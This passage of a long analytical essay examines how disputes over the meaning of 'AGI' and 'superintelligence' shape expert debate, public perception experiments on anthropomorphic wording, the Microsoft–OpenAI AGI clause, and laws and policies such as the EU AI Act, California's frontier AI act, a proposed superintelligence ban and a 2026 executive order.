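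Definitions made up 10.4% of the roots in this debate and 4.1% of the premises, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The same few speakers appear in many of the 255 pairs. When Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.1 percentage points below zero to 16.7 above it. A test that treated the pairs as independent would make the difference look highly significant.

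### What the 4% may leave out

There are several reasons to think that more than 4% of the existential-risk debate is about words.

Speakers often don't state their definitions. About 40% of the definitional premises in the study were implicit, meaning that the models inferred them from the rest of the argument. Koçak and colleagues discuss a similar objection about values, which speakers also tend to leave unsaid. They reply that their method recovers implicit premises instead of discarding them, and that the adversarial collaboration, which gave unstated values months to come out, also pointed to causal beliefs and forecasts. (The collaboration in fact lasted eight weeks.)

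The first reply works less well for definitions. The models recover an implicit premise by adding whatever the argument needs, on the assumption that the speaker is coherent. But when two people use a word in different senses, each argument can be coherent by itself, with no gap to fill. Ana's case for AGI by 2032 and Ben's case for 2060 might both be sound. The difference in meaning appears only when somebody compares them and asks what Ana and Ben each mean by "AGI".

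The procedure could also miss such a dispute in the steps that follow, because it looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition and is badly suited to finding people who are talking about different ones. If the models detect that the speakers mean different things, they should classify the two conclusions as compatible and set the pair aside in the first step, so it is never counted as a divergence. If they don't detect this, they will probably record two conflicting dates for one event and label the divergence a forecast.

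In the debate about relationships, the models found a conflict in only 26% of the optimist–pessimist pairs, which Koçak and colleagues take as an early sign that the two sides are often making claims about different things. In the debate on existential risk, the models set aside 1,656 pairs (18%). Some of these may be verbal disputes and others are presumably arguments about different subjects, but nobody has counted how many there are of each.

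The study probably put some differences of meaning in its causal category. Four speakers argued that a truly intelligent AI would weigh many goals and think about ethics, so it wouldn't pursue one goal at the cost of humanity. The study treats this as a causal claim about what intelligence leads to. But if a system that single-mindedly pursues a destructive goal doesn't count as "truly intelligent", the claim is true by definition. It then leaves open whether somebody could build a system that has a destructive goal and outperforms people at strategy and science, which is what the pessimists fear.

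The labels are also uncertain. When the two models found the same divergence in the existential-risk debate, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time. An error rate near 15% could make a category that contains only 4% of the roots look much larger or smaller than it is. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, which may already have obscured unusual uses of words. The students didn't check how divergences were labelled.

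Finally, the speakers are podcast guests, most of whom never debated each other. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that a real conversation, where people can ask each other what they mean, might resolve some divergences and create new ones. Fridman often asks his guests to clarify their terms, so his interviews may contain less confusion than arguments on social media or in a legislature.

Their second reply, which appeals to the adversarial collaboration, is stronger. The participants had a written definition of catastrophe and weeks to ask each other questions, yet their estimates still ended up at 20% and 0.12%, so differences over the word "catastrophe" can't explain the gap. The groups may still have had different machines in mind when they thought about "powerful AI", as Karger suspects, and neither the podcast study nor Field's survey rules this out.

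A modified version of the podcast study could measure more directly how much of the debate is verbal. Before looking for conflicts, the models would replace words such as "AGI", "control" and "intelligence" with what each speaker meant by them, and human readers would check the replacements against the transcripts. The share of conflicts that disappeared would be a better estimate than the share that a model labels definitional.

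## Whether word choice changes what people believe about AI

Experts who argue about AI can ask each other what they mean, but most other people learn about AI from headlines, advertisements and chatbots. These often use verbs such as "think", "understand" and "hallucinate" to describe what a model does. Critics of this anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities or traits to a machine, say it leads people to overrate AI. If they are right, a journalist's choice of verb could make AI seem more capable or more dangerous to readers who have learned nothing new about it. Several experiments have tested parts of this claim, and most of the effects they measured were small, inconsistent or absent.

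### From "UNDERSTAND" to "probabilistic automation"

In April 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a paper about mistakes that AI researchers make. One was the "wishful mnemonic", as the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's explains. Programmers can name a piece of code whatever they like, and AI researchers often chose names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott warned that a researcher who does this "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". His remedy, quoted in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), was to call the code "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

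McDermott's remedy is an early version of banning the contested word. Researchers could still use the word once they had shown that it fit their program, since he considered a researcher guilty only "until proven innocent".

Mitchell extended the point to tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures. When a model beats the human score, journalists write headlines claiming that computers are better than people at, for example, reading. ARC-AGI-3 could be misread in the same way because its name includes "AGI".

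In February 2026, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender published a detailed version of the critique in the journal First Monday. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* (Glessmer, 2026) summarises their eight categories of anthropomorphic wording, which include verbs of thought, words for emotions, job titles such as "tutor" and biological metaphors such as a model that "consumes" data. Inie et al. suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", saying that a model "reflects" bias instead of showing it, and writing "the students used ChatGPT" instead of "ChatGPT assisted students".

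They warn that the usual wording encourages misplaced trust and makes it less clear who is responsible for bad advice. The wording may also lead people to assume that a system that writes well can give sound medical advice. Some groups, such as elderly people, may be easier to mislead.

Bender and Inie are stricter than McDermott. They hold that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, so nothing a program does could justify calling it that.

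### When a mental word may be the best description

Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, doubts that such wording fools anyone. He points out that we talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and that it's not clear we are making serious claims about what they are. For example, someone who says that her printer hates her still treats it as a machine that needs repair.

A stronger reply is that some mental words carry information that their replacements lose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests saying that an AI system's output contains the answer, instead of saying that the system "knows the answer". Suppose one system names Canberra when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but Sydney when she asks where its parliament meets. Another answers both questions correctly and books her a flight to Canberra. Both systems' outputs contained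 the answer to the first question. "Knows" is a short way to describe what only the second system can do, and it helps the user predict how that system will handle new questions.

Mental words can also help people use these systems. According to *AnthroScore* (2024), which measures anthropomorphic language in research papers and news, instructions such as "Think step-by-step" improve language models' performance on a wide range of tasks. A user who avoided all such words would therefore get worse results, though this doesn't show that the models think.

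However, a word can be accurate for engineers and still mislead other people. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *“Basically pleasant bureaucrat” vs. “Sexy murder poet”* (2026). Their examples include "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent", which have narrow technical definitions but keep their everyday associations. An engineer may use "hallucination" to mean only a false statement in a model's output, while a reader imagines a mind that sees things that aren't there. Experiments can test whether readers do imagine this.

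### The same articles in two wordings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States with no background in computer science and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles.

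Of these participants, 97 read warnings about the dangers of AI. The other 718 read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers made two versions of each explanation by changing verbs that suggest a human mind and sentences that present AI as acting by itself. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

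The questions produced 13 outcomes, which covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data would be if the wording had an effect with how likely they would be if it had none. They treated a factor above 3 in either direction as moderate evidence and anything smaller as inconclusive.

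When the two technologies were pooled, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among people who read the anthropomorphic text about language models and gave a definite answer, the share who expected this rose from 30% to 34%. For language models alone, the data were 1.6 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none, which is very weak evidence, especially for one outcome out of 13.

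Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that describing an output as a system's "judgement" can dilute accountability. In a relevant test, Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. The plainer text about recommendation systems described companies using them to influence what people buy, while the anthropomorphic text described the systems themselves as influencing people. Even so, the pooled results favoured no effect of wording on the ranking of any of the three. Policymakers, who are Brookings' main concern, might react differently from these readers.

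Reading the warnings in a single session did change people's opinions. Ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (Bayes factor about 147,000), and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37). The experiment could therefore detect a shift of that size even in a group of 97.

The study was much less able to detect small shifts. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one, and Hou and colleagues assumed a typical size of one eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved that size, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems, and all the others were inconclusive. The results are therefore much better evidence against large effects than against small ones, although the paper describes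 them as generally consistent across these assumptions.

A single session also can't measure the effect of years of headlines. Nearly 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot, so even those who read the plainer text had probably seen a lot of anthropomorphic language before, and a few pages without it may not undo that. Hou and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter if it reaches a very large population. They did not test whether people rely on AI more in practice, for example by following its medical advice, or how people respond to a chatbot that calls itself "I".

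Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, to test whether they picked up anthropomorphic language from the text. There was weak evidence that the anthropomorphic versions made no difference. People who had read the warnings used more anthropomorphic language afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this increase strong, but it reports a Bayes factor of 2.671, which would be inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

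### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence"

Changing only the name of a system has had clearer effects. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, mostly with people in the United Kingdom. In the first, each of 397 participants saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", with no description of any particular system. They rated what the term referred to on six properties, such as how complex, familiar or human-like it was.

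The term made a large difference to some of these ratings, explaining 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed, and 14% in how human-like it seemed. Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "machine learning", "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model".

Bender and Inie are probably referring to this result when they say research has linked the term "artificial intelligence" with high competence. But "computer" and "computer program" also scored high on competence, and neither term includes the word "intelligence".

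The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. These ratings depended much more on the task than on the term used for the system, which made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, the average ratings for the ten terms differed by less than 0.2 points, while the ratings for the easiest and hardest tasks differed by about 1.8.

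In the second experiment, 622 people read about either a factory worker being assigned to maintain a machine or a customer service worker being evaluated from recordings of his calls. For comparison, some read that a manager had made the decision. The rest read that a system had made it, and the researchers called the system by one of six names. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer. The paper presents these as overall effects, but its regression uses the customer service evaluation as the baseline, so they strictly apply only to that task.

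Which name rated best also depended on the system's task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for trust and fairness when the system evaluated a worker, and the worst when it assigned maintenance. The name had no effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

These differences can change a study's conclusion. Langer and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager when the task was assigning work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". When they used any of the other four names, including Lee's own "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager.

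### Trust in invented products

Two years before the First Monday paper, its three authors and Stefania Druga tested whether anthropomorphic language increases trust, in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). They wrote short advertisements for 16 fictional products, such as a language tutor and a skin-cancer scanner, in eight pairs of similar products. Each of 954 participants saw all the pairs. In every pair, one randomly chosen product had an anthropomorphic description and the other a plain one, and participants chose either the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give better results.

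When people chose which of two products they would trust for themselves, they picked the one described in anthropomorphic terms 2,544 times (51%) and the one described plainly 2,441 times (49%). The difference was not statistically significant. If we treat every choice as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the anthropomorphic share is about 49.6% to 52.4%, so a large overall preference is unlikely.

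Results varied by product. People preferred the anthropomorphic descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems in both of the paper's studies, although the first study's descriptions used verbs of thought and the second's presented the product as acting by itself. The preference may therefore have more to do with the kind of product than with the kind of wording. The researchers also ran many separate tests, so some of the differences between products and age groups may be due to chance.

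The forced choice also has a drawback. Many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the less risky one. One wrote that they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. A strong preference for one product could easily hide a slight preference for one style of description.

Bender and Inie nevertheless wrote in January 2026 that anthropomorphic language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. Their own experiment doesn't support the claim about trust, at least for short product descriptions. They could reply that choosing between two imaginary products doesn't involve relying on either, and that the main danger comes from long use of an actual chatbot. That may be true, but this claim concerns how companies design chatbots as well as how journalists describe them, and it needs different evidence.

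### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers varied | Participants | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues, first experiment | The name, with no description | 397 | How familiar, competent and human-like the system seemed | Ratings against humans on 13 tasks |
| Langer and colleagues, second experiment | The name, in a short story about work | 622 | Trust and fairness, depending on the task | Procedural justice |
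| Inie and colleagues | The wording of short advertisements | 954 | Preferences for a few products | Overall trust |
| Hou and colleagues | The wording of seven or eight pages | 718, plus 97 who read warnings | No outcome clearly, from wording alone | 12 of 13 pooled outcomes |

The effect of a word seems to depend on how much else people know about the technology. Participants in Langer and colleagues' first experiment had only the term on which to base their ratings of the system, while Hou and colleagues' readers had several pages about what the technology does. Langer and colleagues also published their results before the release of ChatGPT, when most people had less experience of AI.

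An impressive name can also make people think more highly of a system's abilities while making them less willing to let it judge anyone. People thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "algorithm", but they trusted it less to evaluate a worker. Critics who say that anthropomorphic language makes people "overrate" AI often treat these two effects as one.

Langer and colleagues suggest two further reasons why a study might find that a system's name has no effect. When people compare the system directly with a human, they may think of it as "not a human" and ignore its name. And when a questionnaire averages several items, a name may raise the score on one item and lower it on another, so the changes cancel out.

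### A changed label, changed content or a changed question

Rewording a sentence about AI can change the label, the content or the question. Langer and colleagues changed the label when they called the same system a "robot" instead of an "algorithm". The warnings differed in content because they made different claims. The question changed when AI researchers were asked to date HLMI and full automation of labor. They gave dates decades apart, but the questions were worded differently and asked about different milestones, so the gap doesn't show that a label alone can sway anyone.

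The answers to Hou and colleagues' questions about losing control of AI show that these effects are easy to confuse. The table gives each group's average agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements that people could lose control.

| What the group read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
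| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Every group agreed less after reading, including the people who had just read about catastrophic risks. The warnings are unlikely to have reassured them, so agreement probably fell because the statements changed. Before reading, participants judged fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off.

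Comparing the groups with each other is fairer, since they all answered the same questions. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings and by an average of 0.54 points in the other four groups, so the warnings probably made people more worried about losing control. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the group that read the warnings and found it inconclusive.

Among people who read the neutral articles, agreement fell about 0.37 points further if the article was about recommendation systems than if it was about language models. Anthropomorphic wording had a much smaller effect. Readers of the anthropomorphic text ended up 0.12 points more worried if it was about language models and 0.06 points less worried if it was about recommendation systems.

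It isn't always obvious whether a new word changes the label or the content. Bender and Inie object to "the model understands" because they think it makes a false claim, while its defenders think the claim may be true, so both sides treat the word as content. Most of Hou and colleagues' readers may have treated it as a label, much as people hear "the car refuses to start" without thinking the car has a will.

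### What about "AGI" and "superintelligence"?

None of these experiments compared "AGI", "superintelligence" and "advanced AI", so they don't show whether a poll would find more concern about AI if it used one term instead of another. They also didn't ask the public what those terms mean. Agüera y Arcas's remark that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence is one expert's impression.

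Such a poll would also be harder to interpret. "Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" can refer to the same program, but "AGI" and "superintelligence" usually refer to machines with different abilities. Suppose 40% of people say they are worried about AGI and 60% about superintelligence. The gap could arise because "superintelligence" sounds more frightening, or because people reasonably think a more capable machine would be more dangerous.

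A pollster could test whether the word itself changes people's answers by randomly dividing them into four groups. Two groups would see only a word, either "AGI" or "superintelligence". The other two would see the same words with an identical description, such as a machine that does every office job better than the people who do it now. If the gap between the two words was 20 points without the description and 2 points with it, most of the gap would have come from people imagining different machines. If it stayed near 20 points, the word itself would be responsible. The pollster could also ask the first two groups whether the machine they imagined exists today, has a body or is conscious, which would show what the public takes each word to mean.

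Until someone runs such a poll, Hou and colleagues' results are weak evidence that milestone words make no difference. A one-sentence poll question gives people little information besides the word itself, so it is closer to Langer and colleagues' first experiment than to eight pages of explanation.

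## Definitions in contracts, laws and government policy

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements until it apparently lapsed in April 2026.

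At first, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The company's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), gave the decision to OpenAI's board and excluded any AGI from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and Fortune (2025) cites reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The charter's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would have given the board little help. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says this definition is neither concrete nor easy to observe. Paraphrases also change the threshold. Fortune's 2025 article describes a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". A system that only equalled office workers could meet Fortune's version but not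 the charter's.

### From a profit test to fixed dates

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had a more concrete test. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. As The Decoder describes the report, a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

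Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a very intelligent system could earn nothing if its owners gave it away. But it makes sense as a contract term, because it let investors keep their rights until OpenAI had a system that could generate the returns it had promised them. The test was still open to dispute because it required only the *ability* to generate the money, so OpenAI might have claimed to meet it based on a sales forecast.

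In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), did not say who would sit on the panel or what definition they would use. In February 2026, the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the contract's definition and procedure were unchanged, but again did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

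Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Is the licence exclusive? | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
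| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms had already limited the effect of declaring AGI. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, but not its licence for the models. The April terms replaced the remaining uncertainty with dates. Payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

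He is probably right about the payments and the licence, but the April announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel, or what happened to Microsoft's rights to research methods. Greg Brockman's reference to "the AGI era" that September had no announced effect on what either company owed the other, although a year earlier a formal declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

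Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, tried to use the same clause in court. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI.

Musk withdrew the suit that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the judge never ruled on the question. He sued again in federal court in August, and that case came to centre on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to operate as a charity.

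A judge would probably have struggled to settle whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk's lawyers could have pointed out that Google DeepMind researchers classed models of that period as "emerging AGI". OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that the same researchers placed that category below what most people mean by AGI. Applying the charter's definition instead would have required measuring how much of the economy's valuable work GPT-4 did better than people, and nobody had done that.

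### Advising a president about AGI

Governments may have to respond to a claim of AGI long before anyone settles whether it is true. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six crisis exercises at RAND about this problem. In the first part of each exercise, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked the US government for support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants had to advise the president on how to respond.

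Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. For example, someone who pictures a system that can do all AI research by itself might expect that within months no one could catch up with the company, while someone who pictures a system that does most office work might think the government has years to consult Congress and its allies. Participants who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

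The exercises are good evidence that people bring different definitions to such a decision and that these definitions affect their advice. They can't show how large the effect is, because RAND didn't assign the definitions, and someone already alarmed about China might have chosen one that made the matter urgent. Girven, writing for the same RAND team, reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 people per session, so around 80 probably took part in the six runs of this scenario. RAND could isolate the effect of the definition by randomly assigning half the groups one written definition of AGI and half another, then comparing their recommendations.

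Participants also had different priorities, and a shared definition of AGI would not have resolved that part of their disagreement. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or countering Chinese progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they want different outcomes or tolerate different risks.

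The participants wanted, among other things, a government that could independently check technical claims and quickly judge whether AGI would give its owner a lasting lead. Officials could do both without deciding what to call the system. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a similar preference among participants in a workshop on AGI and global risk, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. They thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk, and preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work by itself for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

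### How laws avoid the word

Legislators have mostly kept the term "AGI" out of the law and regulated AI models by properties that are easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test such models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

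A common rule of thumb estimates this number for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The second model is probably a little better than the first, but there is no sudden change in ability between the two figures.

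The threshold's main advantage is that developers can tell before training whether they are likely to cross it. Its main weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer training operations. They can also do this by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by letting a finished model spend longer on each problem.

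The Act partly allows for this. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group, based on evidence such as test results and the number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The operation count is therefore a proxy for ability, which officials still have to judge in borderline cases.

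California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, combines three kinds of test. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act defines catastrophic risks mostly by what a model might do, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The risk must also be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

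A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it measures a company's sales rather than what its models can do. A start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell could train an extremely capable model and escape the heavier duties. Lists of dangerous abilities are closer to what people fear, but they cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, as do the safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

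### Banning superintelligence by name

Some campaigners and legislators want to ban the development of superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

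The following September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill counts an AI as artificial superintelligence if it exceeds people's cognitive abilities in most fields or could act in ways that would destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as progressives "drawing a line in the sand" on one type of AI, when industry and government figures were calling for a pause. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

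The first half of this definition is much looser than Bostrom's. He requires an intellect to *greatly* exceed humans in *virtually all* domains, while the bill requires it to surpass them, by any margin, in most fields. This is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The bill also doesn't specify which humans the model must surpass. If they are typical adults, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify, but if they are the best specialists in each field, the ban might not apply for many years.

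The second half of the bill's definition describes a danger instead of a level of ability, so it could cover a narrow system that is only good at designing viruses. This avoids a gap in the Future of Life Institute's definition, under which a system could threaten humanity and still not count as superintelligence because it was bad at law or poetry. But it is hard to prove that a system could destroy humanity if it has never attempted to do so. This uncertainty matters more in the bill than in a public statement because people who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

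Developers could also break a ban on superintelligence before they knew it, because they often learn what a model can do only after training it. The bill tries to prevent this by restricting systems that could help create superintelligence. It would also pause development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The legislators wanted to ban superintelligence by name, but they still needed a count of operations to make the pause enforceable.

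### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

While Congress was receiving the bill, President Trump was using almost the same word, "super intelligence", to mean something else. Croxton's Defense One article *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes him as trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Trump made the rebranding official on 29 September 2026 in an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

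The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. For now, the new term means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in an existing federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that can only recommend films fits this description, so it counts as "Super Intelligence" in the government's official vocabulary.

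The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition and requires him to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could adopt the proposal. Until then, only the label changes, but a new legal definition would change the meaning of every law that relied on it. If Congress replaced the broad definition of AI with one limited to the most advanced systems, a law written to cover ordinary software for screening job applicants might no longer apply to that software.

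Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day with six technology executives. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page document asks companies to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check the safeguards, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. These commitments are voluntary and apply to companies that develop or deploy "frontier models", whether or not the models are superintelligent. The newspaper's account defines neither term. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing, so companies can choose how to test as well as which models to include. If the government later turned the accord into law, as the document says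 it might, legislators would have to define "frontier", perhaps with another threshold based on the number of computing operations.

The new name has also appeared in diplomacy. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. The US said both sides had agreed to the term. China said it valued the US's use of the term, but its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

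So far, the two governments seem to be using different names for the same talks. The difference could become a problem if they tried to agree on limits. A promise not to give "super intelligence" control of nuclear weapons would cover even simple software under the American definition, but only a hypothetical machine under Bostrom's.

Trump has continued to extend his use of the term. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). He later claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he didn't explain who would have to use it.

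### Who benefits from a definition?

Critics often accuse AI companies of choosing definitions that suit their interests. The best evidence is the reported $100 billion profit test, which protected investors and had little to do with intelligence. But contracts normally protect the people who sign them, and OpenAI and Microsoft both agreed to this one. The more serious complaint is that OpenAI gave the public one definition of AGI and its investors another, so people who read its charter could not know what would count as AGI in the company's most important contract.

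The timing of OpenAI's claims is harder to interpret. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. If the company simply called a system AGI whenever that was profitable, it had a strong reason to do so then, but it didn't. This may show restraint, though an early declaration would also have risked a lawsuit from the partner that supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power. Brockman began talking about "the AGI era" only after the clause had apparently lapsed and the claim had become much less risky. That timing fits the critics' account, but also the simpler explanation that he said it because Astra was much more capable than earlier models.

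Companies can also have reasons to avoid the term "AGI". In 2024, OpenAI introduced a five-level scale of progress and placed itself near the second level. A Fortune journalist suggested that this let the company look successful without frightening people by mentioning AGI. That was a guess about motives, and OpenAI may just have found a scale more useful.

OpenAI's opponents also have interests in how these terms are defined. Musk, who owned a competitor, would have gained from a definition of AGI loose enough to include GPT-4, while OpenAI was safer with a strict one. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can attract more signatures by defining it strictly, because few people want a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, but a law with a looser definition would stop more projects. A strict definition of AGI helps protect the reputation of a sceptic who has spent years predicting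 that current methods will fail, because it makes those predictions less likely to be wrong.

These motives are a good reason to read a definition carefully, but they don't make the definition bad. The definition in OpenAI's charter would be just as hard to apply if the company had never taken money from Microsoft. Whatever their motives, the ban's sponsors would still have to specify which humans a superintelligence must surpass.
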